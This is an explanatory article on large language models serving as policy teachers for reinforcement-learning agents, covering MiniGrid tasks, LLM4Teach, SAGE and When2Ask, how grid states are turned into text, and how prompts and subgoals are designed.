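# Large Language Models as Policy Teachers for Reinforcement-Learning Agents

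## What a language-model teacher does for a reinforcement-learning agent

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward when it does well, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. A large language model is a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text to produce text, and it can reason in words about situations in which it has never acted. Since 2023, several research groups have used language models to teach reinforcement-learning agents. During training, the language model receives a description of the agent's situation and suggests what to do next. The agent, called the student, is a much smaller network that learns from both the suggestions and the environment's rewards. After training, it acts alone. A vision-language model, which takes in images as well as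 text, can also be the teacher.

### States, actions and rewards

A toy problem from MiniGrid, an open-source library of small grid worlds, can introduce the vocabulary. The Farama Foundation's documentation describes a triangular agent that navigates mazes and handles doors, keys and boxes. In *Large Language Model as a Policy Teacher for Training Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023) built a MiniGrid task called ColoredDoorKey, in which the agent has to find a key and unlock the exit door of a room. Suppose the agent sees a red key, a blue key and a blue door. Only the blue key is useful, because a MiniGrid key unlocks a door of its own colour (*Reinforcement Learning with Competitive Ensembles of Information-Constrained Primitives*, 2019).

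The state is the situation at one moment: where the walls, keys and door are, where the agent stands, which way it faces and what it holds. The agent usually sees only part of the state. The Farama Foundation's *Door Key* page says that in the library's standard key-and-door task, the agent sees 7 by 7 tiles, with three numbers for each tile, and has seven actions, including turn left, turn right, move forward and pick up. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. These probabilities are close to arbitrary before training, and learning consists of adjusting them.

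Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formal version, the Markov decision process $\langle S, A, T, R, \gamma \rangle$. $S$ and $A$ are the sets of states and actions, $T$ gives the probability of each next state once the agent has acted, $R$ is the reward function, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return,

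$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. Zhou and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99 in MiniGrid, so a reward 50 steps away counts for about 60 per cent of an immediate one.

MiniGrid gives a reward only at the end of an episode (one attempt, from start to success or failure). According to *Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an agent that succeeds receives $1 - 0.9 \times (\text{steps taken} / \text{step limit})$, and one that runs out of time or walks into lava receives zero. Success at half the step limit therefore earns 0.55, and picking up the right key on the way earns nothing by itself. This sparse reward is the main reason learning from scratch is slow. The learning algorithm makes actions more likely when they have led to more reward than usual, so if every episode ends in zero, it has no differences in reward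 to learn from.

An agent that picks at random among seven actions has about a one in 280 million chance of producing any particular sequence of ten. Many different sequences open the door, so the real odds are much better, but they worsen quickly as the room grows. In *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy*, Bonetta, Merler and colleagues (2026) ran proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm, on FrozenLake, a grid of ice with holes in it where only reaching the goal brings a reward. The map changed with every episode, and after five million steps the best average return was 0.003 out of a possible 1.

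### Options

Letting the agent choose among options, which are ready-made skills that run for several steps, can shorten the search. The standard definition, from 1999 work by Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh, describes an option as a triple $(I, \pi, \beta)$, where $I$ is the set of states in which the option may start, $\pi$ is the policy that picks the low-level actions while it runs, and $\beta$ is the condition under which it stops. Zhou and colleagues use five options in MiniGrid: explore, go to, pick up, drop and open. "Go to the blue key" may start in any state. Its policy is a path-planning algorithm that issues turns and forward moves, and it stops when the agent reaches the key. "Explore" scans the unseen part of the grid row by row and stops once the walls in view form a closed area. "Open" lasts a single step.

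With options, opening the blue door takes a handful of choices instead of dozens. Options also suit a language model, which is better at producing statements like "pick up the blue key" than at working out whether a triangle on a grid should turn left. But someone has to supply the options. Zhou and colleagues prepared their MiniGrid options on the simplest of their four tasks and trained two more for a robot simulator, so part of what their students can do comes from the options rather than from the teacher.

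### Why the language model does not simply act

If a language model encodes the fact that blue keys open blue doors, an agent could query it at every step and follow its suggestions. Researchers run this arrangement, here called teacher alone, as a comparison. Bonetta and colleagues list its drawbacks. Every decision requires a call to a large model, which is slow and expensive. A frozen model also does not improve with experience. If it tends to pick the first key in the description, it will still do so in the thousandth episode, even if that key keeps failing to open the door.

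The student can be much smaller than its teacher. In MiniGrid, the student that Zhou and colleagues trained has about 24,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), while its teacher has 130 billion, more than five million times as many. In their robot experiment, the student has 10 million parameters and the teacher has 7 billion.

Using a teacher only moves some of this computation from deployment to training. In the MiniGrid experiments, the teacher's influence lasts for 2,000 rounds of ten episodes each, or 20,000 episodes, and the published procedure prompts the teacher at every step. The extra computation is worthwhile if the finished agent will run for a long time, or on a device that cannot host a large model or wait for its responses. A better language model would weaken the argument from repeated mistakes, and on the easiest of the four MiniGrid tasks the teacher alone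 already did slightly better than the student. However, calling a better model at every step would still cause delays.

### Advice compared with reward

A language model can help a learning agent in several other ways. In *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree*, Pternea, Singh and colleagues (2024) sort the methods in which a language model assists training according to whether it takes over the reward, the goal or the policy. Cao and colleagues instead divide the field by the model's role, as information processor, reward designer, decision-maker or generator. A teacher that advises actions falls under policy in the first scheme and decision-maker in the second. The closest alternative is a language model that writes the reward function or scores the agent's behaviour.

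A model can score an action only after the agent has taken it, but it can recommend an action the agent has never tried, such as picking up the blue key in the first episode. This difference matters most in tasks where the agent would otherwise rarely succeed. Scores are useful in tasks where it is hard to specify what counts as success. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat the approaches as complementary, with rewards from a model suited to tasks where reward design is the obstacle, and advice to tasks where the obstacle is the amount of experience the agent needs. They think demonstration trains faster than evaluation if the teacher is highly qualified, which is a demanding condition, and they guess that one model could do both jobs.

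Each can fail in a different way. Cao and colleagues warn that extra rewards meant to guide an agent can steer it towards a worse policy. Bonetta and colleagues note that methods that ask a vision-language model which of two moments in a game looks better have difficulty in many tasks because the two look almost the same. An adviser doesn't have to make that comparison, but its answer has to be something the agent can do, a requirement that doesn't apply to a scorer because it only outputs a number.

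### Where the idea comes from

Artificial agents were advising each other before large language models existed. In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) had a reinforcement-learning agent, already trained on a task, watch a beginner and suggest actions a fixed number of times. Their tasks were the arcade game Pac-Man and Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They chose action advice because the two agents only need to share a set of actions, and can perceive the world differently and learn by different algorithms. This is why a language model could later serve as a teacher, though it has almost nothing else in common with a small control network. Torrey and Taylor also found that the effect of the same amount of advice depended on when the student got it, and they cautioned that too much could hinder a student that differs greatly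 from its teacher.

Policy distillation dropped the budget and copied the teacher's whole policy. In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) recorded the values that trained networks assigned to each possible action in Atari games, then trained new networks to reproduce the actions' relative values. Students with a fifteenth of the teacher's parameters played about as well as the teacher. In a comparison on four games, students that learned from the values of all the actions did better on every game than students that learned only the teacher's top choice. On Breakout, they reached 95 per cent of the teacher's score, compared with 78 per cent for students that learned only the top choice. Language-model teachers can similarly give soft advice, which assigns probabilities to actions or options, or hard advice, which names a single one.

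Distillation of this kind did not use the game's rewards to train the student. Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018) reintroduced them in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their student plays for itself and learns from reward, with an added penalty for differing from the teacher, and the weight of that penalty falls as training goes on. On a suite of thirty three-dimensional tasks, a large student with a small teacher finished with a score of 56.9, against the teacher's 39.7. By then the penalty had long been close to zero. Learning from reward while the penalty fades lets a student surpass a mediocre teacher, and any scheme with a language model as teacher depends on this.

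Somebody first had to train all these teachers on the task, or on something very like it. Two papers suggested a way to avoid this. Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, asked general-purpose language models to break chores such as making breakfast into steps. The plans read well, but only 18 per cent were executable in a simulated household. Matching each step to an action the simulator accepts raised this to 79 per cent, but made the plans somewhat less likely to accomplish the chore. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, worked with a real kitchen robot that had a fixed set of skills. For each skill, they multiplied the language model's probability that it was a useful next step by a learned estimate of the robot's chance of completing it in its current situation. The robot then carried out the skill with the highest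 product. It performed nearly twice as well as versions without that estimate. In both systems, though, the agent relies on the language model to plan every job, and no student learns to replace it.

LLM4Teach, which Zhou and colleagues released in November 2023 and presented at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2024, combines these ideas. A language model chooses among ready-made options, as with the kitchen robot. The student learns from reward while also being trained to imitate the teacher, and the weight on imitation shrinks over time, as in kickstarting. The teachers were general chat models, ChatGLM-turbo in MiniGrid and Vicuna-7b in the robot simulator, and neither had been trained on the tasks. SAGE, a similar 2026 system by Bonetta and colleagues, uses a vision-language model and consults it only when the student's policy is uncertain.

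### The simulated homes

Grid worlds take little compute to run and are easy to inspect, but they leave out most of what makes household tasks hard. Two other environments include some of these difficulties. One is Habitat, a simulation platform for robots that navigate indoor spaces and rearrange objects. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment there, a robot with a wheeled base, a jointed arm and a depth camera on its head must drive to a table without collisions and pick up an object. Each of the robot's actions is a set of eleven numbers. The language model is badly suited to producing such output, and it doesn't have to because it chooses among options such as "navigate" and "pick" instead.

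ALFWorld, which Shridhar and colleagues introduced in *ALFWorld* (2020), presents household chores in words. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes it as a translation of visual tasks into text. An episode might open with a list of the furniture in view and the task of putting a pillow in an armchair. The agent replies with commands such as "take", "open" or "heat". The version that Bonetta and colleagues use adds images and supplies the admissible actions, which are the ones the environment accepts in the current state.

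### One decision in outline

In the room with two keys, the student sees the scene as a block of numbers, but the teacher works in text. A small program therefore writes a state description saying that the agent sees a red key, a blue key and a blue door. A prompt adds the task and instructions to summarise the scene, reason about it and then decide. Prompts that ask for intermediate reasoning are called chain-of-thought prompts. Suppose the model's reply ends with the decision to pick up the red key. Zhou and colleagues give this answer as an example of what a language model can get wrong.

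The next step is to check whether the agent can carry out the answer. An answer fails if the software cannot parse it, if it names no available action, or if it asks for something impossible in the current state. The designer then needs a way to repair the answer or a fallback action to replace it. "Pick up the red key" passes because the key is there and the option exists. The check cannot detect that this answer is a grounding error, a decision that sounds sensible but does not fit the rules of the environment.

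The wrong answer therefore becomes advice, which the option's own policy translates into a low-level action, perhaps a left turn towards the red key. In LLM4Teach, the student has already made its own move, and the advice is only a training target. The update shifts the student's probabilities towards the teacher's and, at the same time, towards actions that have earned reward. In SAGE, by contrast, the agent makes the move that the teacher suggests.

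If the teacher keeps recommending the red key, the student will at first learn to fetch it, even though carrying it to the blue door earns nothing. But the student's policy is still partly random, so it occasionally unlocks the door with the blue key and receives a reward between 0.1 and 1. The update then strengthens the choices that led to the reward. As the teacher's weight falls, these rewards have more influence on what the student learns, and in ColoredDoorKey, Zhou and colleagues' students eventually did better than the teacher alone. After training, the small network chooses between the keys without the language model.

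## Describing the agent's surroundings in text

In LLM4Teach, a parser turns the student's array of numbers into a text description of the state. When2Ask, a related system from the same laboratory, has a similar component called a translator. *Enabling Intelligent Interactions between an Agent and an LLM* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents When2Ask for agents that keep a language model after training and use a learned policy to decide when to query it for a new plan. Both systems convert observations to text in much the same way. This step limits how good the advice can be, because the text is the model's only source of information about the room.

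### From an array to a sentence

In When2Ask's version of MiniGrid, the observation covers the whole grid, with four numbers for each cell. All four are −1 if the agent has not yet explored the cell. Otherwise they are codes for the object in the cell, its colour, its state and the agent's direction. A direction code of 4 means that the agent is not in that cell. *Words as Beacons* (Ruiz-Gonzalez, Andres and colleagues, 2024) lists MiniGrid's codes for objects, colours and states. An empty cell is 1, a wall 2, a door 4 and a key 5. Red is 0 and blue is 2. A door's state is 0 if open, 1 if closed and 2 if locked.

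Suppose the agent is in a small room and holds a blue key. In the map below, `#` is a wall, `k` a red key, `D` a locked red door, `>` the agent (facing right) and `?` an unexplored cell.

```
#####
#k..#
#...D
#>..#
####?
```

The array contains $[5, 0, 0, 4]$ for the key's cell, $[4, 0, 2, 4]$ for the door's and $[-1, -1, -1, -1]$ for the unexplored corner. Hu and colleagues' translator first uses the simulator's built-in interface to identify each object in the agent's field of view, then inserts the names into a fixed template. Zhou and colleagues' parser also fills a template with every item in view, and adds whatever the agent is holding. For this room, it turns the array's hundred numbers into the fourteen-word sentence they give as an example: "The agent observes a red key, a red door, and holds a blue key."

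The text changes as the agent explores. In one episode that Hu and colleagues illustrate, it starts as "observed nothing", becomes "observed green key", and later mentions a green door and the green key in the agent's hand.

This kind of template keeps the facts the colour rule depends on. The agent in the example has the wrong key and can see the right one, so a model that applies the rule can work out that the agent should swap them. Because the layout is fixed, a single worked example in the prompt can resemble every later query.

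### What the sentence leaves out

The sentence omits where the objects and walls are, how far away the objects are, whether the door is locked and what happened earlier in the episode. Much of this doesn't matter if the teacher chooses among options. It can recommend "go to the red key" without being given the key's location, because the path planner inside the option has the grid. But the sentence would give the teacher no basis for choosing between turning left and moving forward.

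Some choices among options do depend on the missing facts, though. In DivergedDoorKey, one of Zhou and colleagues' tasks, the agent may leave by either of two exit doors. A teacher that reads only a list of objects cannot determine which door is nearer or, if no door is in view, whether any part of the room remains unexplored. If the agent has just tried a red key on a blue door, the next description is the same as the one before the attempt, so it gives the teacher no reason to choose a different option.

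This limit can be stated exactly. Write $c(s)$ for the description of state $s$, and $P(k \mid c(s))$ for the probability that the teacher recommends option $k$. Suppose two states have the same description $c$, but option $a$ is the only right choice in the first and option $b$ the only right choice in the second. Then

$$P(a \mid c) + P(b \mid c) \le 1,$$

so in at least one of the two states, the teacher gives the right option a probability of one half or less. A better language model cannot get round this, because the fact that separates the two states never reaches it. A prompt that also includes earlier observations and answers might.

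Hu and colleagues found an example in ColoredDoorKey of a text description that omits something the language model needs. The agent is carrying a purple key and can see a yellow key and a yellow door. The model correctly plans to go to the yellow key and pick it up. The agent has to put down the purple key first, so it turns left to drop it. The turn changes where the yellow key lies relative to the agent, but the translator produces the same text before and after: yellow key observed, yellow door observed, carrying purple key. An agent that queries the model at every step therefore gets the same plan again, starting with "go to" instead of continuing with the pickup, and fails the task.

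The success rates suggest that such cases are common in this task. Over 500 trials, the agent that asked at every step opened the door 49 per cent of the time, while an agent that asked at random on half of the steps opened it 81 per cent of the time. In two easier tasks with a single key, both agents succeeded every time. Hu and colleagues trace only certain failures to the translator, so it may not account for the whole gap. But asking less often would probably not help so much if the translator always described the scene adequately. When2Ask's learned policy reached 83 per cent, and in the scene with the purple key it did not ask again until the agent had picked up the yellow one.

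LLM4Teach's student chooses its own actions, so repeated advice cannot trap it in quite this way. But if the text had the same flaw, the student would still get "go to the key" as its training target when it should be picking the key up.

### Other ways to report the state

Missing facts can be added to the template, but only if someone foresees which ones will matter. *Collaborating with language models for embodied reasoning* (Dasgupta, Kaeser-Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead trains a model to do part of the describing. Its system has a language model that plans, an actor that carries out the instructions and a reporter that turns what happened into text that should be true and relevant. In one of the paper's grid-world tasks, the right object to pick up depended on whether another object was close to a wall. The reporter received the scene as pixels and chose between two fixed sentences,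 one for "close to" the wall and one for "far from" it. Its choices were arbitrary at first, and its only training signal was the reward at the end of the episode. Because the planner already understood English, a false report tended to send the actor to the wrong object, so the reporter learned to pick the true sentence. Its training converged after 500 frames, compared with about 100,000 for the actor, but could still be slow because each episode might need several calls to the planner.

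The designers wrote both sentences. The reporter learned which one fitted a scene, but it could not have learned that distance from the wall was worth mentioning.

Irrelevant text also does some harm. When Dasgupta and colleagues had the reporter send lines like "I have moved left" 20 per cent of the time, performance fell, and it fell more with a 7-billion-parameter planner than with a 70-billion-parameter one. The larger model often repeated its instruction until a useful report arrived. Once the prompt included an example of this strategy, it did as well as it had without the irrelevant lines. *Selective Perception* (Kolby Nottingham and colleagues, 2023) uses reinforcement learning to optimise which information goes into the prompt. Zhou and colleagues note that this shortens the input, but that the finished agent still needs the language model.

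A designer can also put the whole grid in the prompt instead of selecting what to describe. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues gave three language models a matrix of code numbers with a legend, and asked for a list of intermediate targets with their coordinates. They did this for 1,000 levels of each of six MiniGrid tasks. In one task with a key and a locked door, DeepSeek-coder-33b named the right object for 91 per cent of the targets but gave the right cell for only 33 per cent. Llama3-70b gave the right cell for 97 per cent in the same task, but for only 54 per cent in a task with four rooms, where its answers were 3.7 cells off on average. A model can therefore lose information while reading the grid, even when the prompt leaves nothing out. These models came out in 2023 and 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

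In the simulated homes, the raw observation is a camera image. Zhou and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both convert it into a list of the objects in view, which Hu and colleagues format as a Python list. This is enough for the teacher to switch from "navigate" to "pick" when an apple appears, but it doesn't show whether the arm can reach the apple from where the robot stands.

Although SAGE gives the image itself to a vision-language model, Bonetta and colleagues still add text in most of their environments. Their MiniGrid prompts explain what the colours and the triangle mean, and give the agent's direction in words even though the triangle already shows it. In ALFWorld, the prompt includes a written observation, such as a list of what is on the countertop. The FrozenLake prompt explains the symbols but doesn't describe the current map, and the teacher sometimes misjudges where the holes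 are.

### Experiments that vary the format

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 gave models the same situations in different forms. Martorell (2025), in *From Text to Space*, placed an agent and a goal in an empty 5-by-5 grid and asked Llama 3 models of six sizes to choose up, down, left or right at each step. The experiment used six text formats with identical information. Two used coordinates, two laid out the grid in symbols or words, and two described it in prose. Jiang, Luo and Meng (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, used small mazes and asked three models from 2024 to write out the entire path in one answer. Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *GlyphBench*, used Craftax, a much larger survival game in which the agent explores, gathers resources and descends through nine floors. They compared the game's original text output, a symbol map with a legend, and the rendered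 image.

| Experiment and measure | Coordinates | Prose | Symbol map | Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martorell: trials solved by the 8-billion-parameter Llama | 66% | at most 30% | 30% | – |
| Jiang and colleagues: small mazes solved, mean | 34% | 27% | 15% | 7% |
| Creus Castanyer and colleagues: share of maximum reward, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% (original text) | – | 11.4% | 3.7% |

Coordinates were the best format on the small grids and the worst in Craftax, probably because Craftax has more things to keep track of. With one agent and one goal, the model can find the direction to the goal by subtracting one pair of coordinates from the other. In a crowded world, it has to rebuild a map from a long list before it can work out which things are next to each other. Creus Castanyer and colleagues suggest that their symbol map helps by removing this step. Their result is based on five episodes per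 format, and they designed the symbol format themselves, but it also performed best with the two other models they tested.

Performance also depends on the model's size. Martorell's smallest models solved about 10 per cent of trials in almost every format, which is close to chance. The two largest solved at least 74 per cent in every format, and the 90-billion-parameter model reached 98 per cent with coordinates. Format mattered most for the models in between, which could do the task but not reliably. A MiniGrid room with two keys and a door is closer to Martorell's grid than to Craftax, so adding coordinates to the template would be a simple way to try to restore the positions it drops.

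Jiang and colleagues got a much larger gain by consulting the model only at junctions, with a prompt that identified the place as a junction. A simple program walked along the corridors and backed out of dead ends. This raised GPT-4o's success rate on medium-sized mazes by up to 92 percentage points, but the advantage largely disappeared in mazes 30 cells wide. LLM4Teach similarly leaves path planning to the "go to" option.

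Whether text or images work better depends heavily on what the text contains. In *VisGym* (2026), models handled visual information better as text than as an image in all but one task, and repeated the same action much less often. In *SimWorld Studio* (2026), agents that had to find an object did better with colour and depth images together than with text, but the text gave only the distance and bearing to the goal. With this text alone, a 27-billion-parameter model still succeeded in about 46 per cent of episodes in familiar settings, compared with 7 per cent for a 9-billion-parameter model.

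Images can also use fewer tokens (the units in which a model processes its input) than a complete text description. In *VISTA* (2026), a system for playing interactive games, a grid of 64 by 64 cells took roughly 4,000 tokens as text and 308 as an image. Over a whole game, the text version used 71.9 million tokens and the image version 30.7 million. Shrinking the image cut its token count by a further 75 per cent with comparable performance. MiniGrid rooms are far smaller than this, and a template sentence is shorter than either a full text array or an image, so token use is a reason to avoid full arrays in large environments, but not to use images everywhere.

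The age of an observation can matter as much as its format. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) tested a robot agent driven by GPT-6 Astra on 200 task instances. The agent succeeded on 83 per cent when it received camera images after every move and on 68.5 per cent when it had to request them. Making images optional didn't save tokens on the tasks that both versions solved, where each took in about 1.07 million per episode.

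More accurate text does not always produce more success, so a higher success rate does not prove that a description is better. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), a model trying to open a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle, succeeded 23.3 per cent of the time when it received the true outcome of each action. When the experimenters reversed 40 per cent of the reported outcomes at random, the success rate rose to almost three times that level. The paper cautions that this need not reflect better reasoning. The false reports may sometimes have stopped the model from repeating a failed action, much as asking less often helped the agent with the purple key.

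All these experiments tested a language model acting alone, without training a student on its advice. They show which formats lead to better decisions, but not how much of the improvement would carry over to a student.

### What a robot would have to perceive

Template descriptions rely on a simulator that already stores the identity of every object. Hu and colleagues say they assume an expert translator is available, and Dasgupta and colleagues note that most environments have no reporter that is always accurate. In the Habitat experiments, the robot's camera records only a 256 by 256 grid of distances, with no colours or labels, but the language model receives a list of named objects. A physical robot would need a recognition system to produce that list, and the system would make mistakes. If it missed the apple, the teacher would recommend more searching, and if it misread a key's colour,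 the teacher would recommend the wrong key. The published results don't include errors of this kind.

This is less of a problem for a teacher than for a planner that stays in use after deployment, because a teacher needs the text only during training. A designer can train the student in simulation, using the simulator's labels, and then deploy it to work from its own sensors. Those labels would not be available if the student were trained on a physical robot.

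A simulator can also give the teacher information that the student lacks. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues' language models receive the whole level, while the learning agent sees only the 7 by 7 cells in front of it. Similarly, a robot searching for an object would not normally have the distance and bearing that *SimWorld Studio* provides. If a teacher recommends turning left because of a key behind a wall, nothing in the student's observation explains the advice. In another level, the same view might come with advice to turn right, and a student without memory could only learn a mixture of the two. Zhou and colleagues avoid most of this problem by describing only what the agent can see and what it holds.

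## Prompting for a scene summary, reasoning and an action

The prompt contains the state description, an explanation of the task, a list of the actions the agent can take and the required answer format.

### The three stages in LLM4Teach

Zhou and colleagues begin their prompt for ColoredDoorKey with an instruction block that briefly introduces the task and the reasoning steps. An example block then gives one arbitrary example of a complete answer. When the model receives a new state description, it summarises the scene, reasons about what the agent should do, and states its decision.

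The order matters because a language model generates each token from the text before it, including what it has already written. The summary places the relevant facts just before the reasoning and lets a person checking the log see whether the model misread the description. The reasoning works out what those facts imply, such as which key fits the door, so the model does not have to choose an option directly from a list of objects. The decision has to be short and in a fixed form because a program reads it.

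The prompt below has the same structure, but the wording is an illustration and not Zhou and colleagues' own.

```
INSTRUCTIONS
An agent is in a room and has to unlock the exit door.
A key opens only a door of its own colour.
The agent can carry one object at a time.
```

The agent can do one of these things next:
- explore: search the part of the room it has not seen
- go to [object]: walk to an object it has seen
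- pick up [object]: take an object it has reached
- drop: put down the object it is holding
- open [door]: use its key on a door it has reached

Answer in three steps.
Summary: give the facts that matter for the task.
Reasoning: work out what the agent should do next.
Decision: write one option from the list and nothing else.

EXAMPLE
Observation: The agent observes a green door, and holds a green key.
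Summary: The agent has a green key and can see a green door.
Reasoning: The colours match, so this key opens the door.
The agent has to reach the door before it can open it.
Decision: go to the green door

CURRENT OBSERVATION
The agent observes a red key, a blue key and a blue door,
and holds nothing.
```

A good answer would be:

```
Summary: There is a blue door. There are two keys, one red and
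one blue, and the agent is not holding either of them.
Reasoning: Only a blue key opens a blue door, so the red key is
no use here. The agent needs the blue key and has to reach it first.
Decision: go to the blue key
```

The second line of the instructions states that colours must match. Without it, the model would have to know or guess this rule, and "pick up the red key" would be a more likely answer. Each rule of this kind should improve the advice, but more of the knowledge then comes from the designer and less from the language model. The example uses a different colour and a later point in the task, so the model cannot succeed by copying the example's decision.

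Because the observation doesn't show when the agent has reached the blue key, the designer would also have to add either the distance to each object or the last option the agent completed.

### Listing actions and giving examples

In MiniGrid, SAGE prompts its vision-language model for a single movement, so its prompts need much more explanation. In the Fetch task, the agent has to pick up a named object, and picking up the wrong one ends the episode without reward. Bonetta and colleagues' Fetch prompt describes what each of the seven actions does and how the triangle's direction changes the effect of "move forward". It then instructs the model to identify the target, locate it on the grid, pick it up if it is directly ahead, and otherwise turn and move towards it, preferring moves to turns. Two worked examples follow. The model writes its reasoning inside one pair of tags and the number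 of its chosen action inside another, and the software ignores any other text.

This procedure describes in words roughly what the "go to" option in LLM4Teach does in code. It also shows how much a designer can put into a prompt. An ordinary program could follow the same steps if it could read the grid, and Bonetta and colleagues used a rule-based program as a perfect teacher for comparison. In Fetch, the vision-language model mainly contributes by reading the image.

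Listing the permitted actions in the prompt keeps the model from choosing one the environment doesn't accept. In ALFWorld the admissible actions change from step to step, so the SAGE prompt inserts the current list and asks the model to choose an action by number. A MiniGrid action such as "toggle" also needs an explanation, unlike a command such as "open microwave 1". Explanations do not always work. Bonetta and colleagues report that Gemma 3-27B, one of their two teachers, often struggled to understand what the MiniGrid actions do, and it scored zero on all three MiniGrid tasks when it acted alone.

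The prompts contain between zero and four examples. SAGE uses two for the grid worlds and four for ALFWorld, which has more kinds of step to illustrate. Hu and colleagues use examples in When2Ask mainly to set the output format. They do not try to cover every rule, and they expect the model to handle colours not mentioned in the examples.

Examples can also introduce mistakes. One of Bonetta and colleagues' tasks is EZPoints, a card game in which the agent builds a formula equal to 12 from two cards. In one of the three worked examples for this game, the formula so far is "10" in the observation but "7" in the reasoning. Nobody has measured whether this affected the teacher.

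When2Ask prompts for reasoning only where the task seems to need it. In four of its five MiniGrid tasks, the examples in the prompt go straight from observation to plan. For the fifth, ColoredDoorKey, Hu and colleagues include the intermediate inferences in the examples. This is reasonable because the next step follows almost directly from what the agent sees when there is one key and one door, while several coloured keys require a comparison. But they also switched from a 7-billion-parameter model to a 13-billion-parameter one for this task, and they don't report results with only one of the two changes. In Habitat, their prompt has a short instruction and no examples.

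### Asking for a list of subgoals

In *Words as Beacons*, Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues query the model at the start of an episode instead of at every step. They send three prompts in sequence, keeping the model's earlier answers in its context. The first has the model describe its knowledge of MiniGrid. The second gives the legend for the grid and has the model describe the state. The third contains the grid and has the model write a numbered list of subgoals, each with a short instruction and a pair of coordinates. It also includes a reminder that locked doors need keys and rules out subgoals about movement. In the published templates, only the third prompt has a slot for the grid, so it is unclear what the model can describe in response to the second.

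The prompt includes no worked examples because Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues wanted the subgoals to come from the model's own reasoning, not from imitation of a sample answer.

The software can pass a subgoal such as "pick up the key", with its coordinates, to the student in three forms:

- a relative position, which gives the horizontal and vertical distance from the student to the target;
- an object code, which gives the target's type, colour and state in the numbers that the student already sees in its observations;
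- a language embedding, which turns the instruction into 384 numbers that represent its meaning.

The student does not imitate an action here. It earns an extra reward for reaching each subgoal:

$$r_t = r^{e}_t + \alpha\, r^{g}_t, \qquad r^{g}_t = 1 - \frac{t_g}{t_{\max}},$$

where $r^e_t$ is the environment's reward, $t_g$ is the number of steps the student took to reach the subgoal, and $t_{\max}$ is the step limit. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.2. A student that reaches the key in 30 steps out of 300 therefore earns $0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.18$. With a high $\alpha$, the student relied too much on subgoals that might be wrong.

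Object codes worked better than relative positions, especially in the harder tasks. In the largest key-and-corridor task, students struggled to learn from relative positions even when every subgoal was correct, because the straight line to the target often ran into a wall. The embeddings were harder to learn from because they are long and the model can phrase the same subgoal in many ways. Students that received the extra reward without seeing the subgoals did about as well as students that had both, so the finished agent can run without the language model. Students that saw the subgoals but got no extra reward learned only the tasks where the final reward was fairly close.

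Getting every subgoal in a list right is harder than choosing one good next step. In the hardest of the six tasks, each level had four subgoals, and all three models named the right object for about half of them. If the errors had been independent, each model would have produced between 50 and 75 perfect lists in 1,000 levels. Llama3-70b produced none, Qwen1.5-72b one and DeepSeek-coder-33b fourteen. The models therefore probably missed the same kinds of subgoal across levels.

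This affects how to read the training results, in which students learned 30 to 200 times faster than with two earlier methods that train their teachers from scratch. Querying a language model for every training episode would have been slow, so Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues simulated each model from its measured error rate when subgoals were given as relative positions or object codes. A program started with the correct subgoals and replaced some of them with other objects or positions. If it introduced these errors independently for each subgoal, the simulated teacher would have given complete, correct lists more often than the real one.

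More accurate subgoals did not always train a better student either. In the largest key-and-corridor task, DeepSeek named the right objects least often, but its simulated subgoals led to the fastest learning. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that its mistakes sometimes put the target closer to the student, so the student collected small rewards sooner.

### How much history to include

LLM4Teach's state description covers only the present. In SAGE's MiniGrid prompts, the section headed "History" contains only the direction the agent is facing. By contrast, the ALFWorld prompt in *One Act, Many Masks* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents for long tasks, gives the number of steps so far and the most recent observations and actions, followed by the current observation and the admissible actions.

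*Belief-State Engine* (2026) describes the role of history with a formula. A language model that acts through a prompt has the policy

$$\pi(a \mid h) = \Pr_{y \sim q(\cdot \mid \phi(h))}\big[\psi(y) = a\big],$$

where $h$ is the history of observations and actions, $\phi$ writes it out as a prompt, $q$ is the model's probability distribution over replies $y$, and $\psi$ extracts an action from the reply. Chain-of-thought prompts and written memories change $\phi$ and $\psi$. They can change the probabilities a great deal, but the result is still a rule that maps a history to action probabilities. If $\phi$ drops a fact about the past, the model can at best infer it.

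*MIRA* (2026), which describes a reinforcement-learning agent that receives limited guidance from language models, reports a case of this kind in a version of the key-and-door task. The prompt described the agent as having explored enough, and no key was in view. GPT-o4-mini and Gemini gave different but plausible advice. The agent had probably collected the key already, so only the advice to stop trying to pick one up fitted the situation. The other advice lowered the agent's performance. Zhou and colleagues' template includes a line stating what the agent holds, which would have removed the ambiguity.

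Including the full history makes the prompt longer at every step. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) replaces it with a short running record. In a task from BabyAI, part of the MiniGrid library, the record contains the agent's position and heading, calculated from its own moves, and where it last saw the target. This cut the average input by 95 per cent. The reduction in ALFWorld was at most 71 per cent because episodes there are much shorter.

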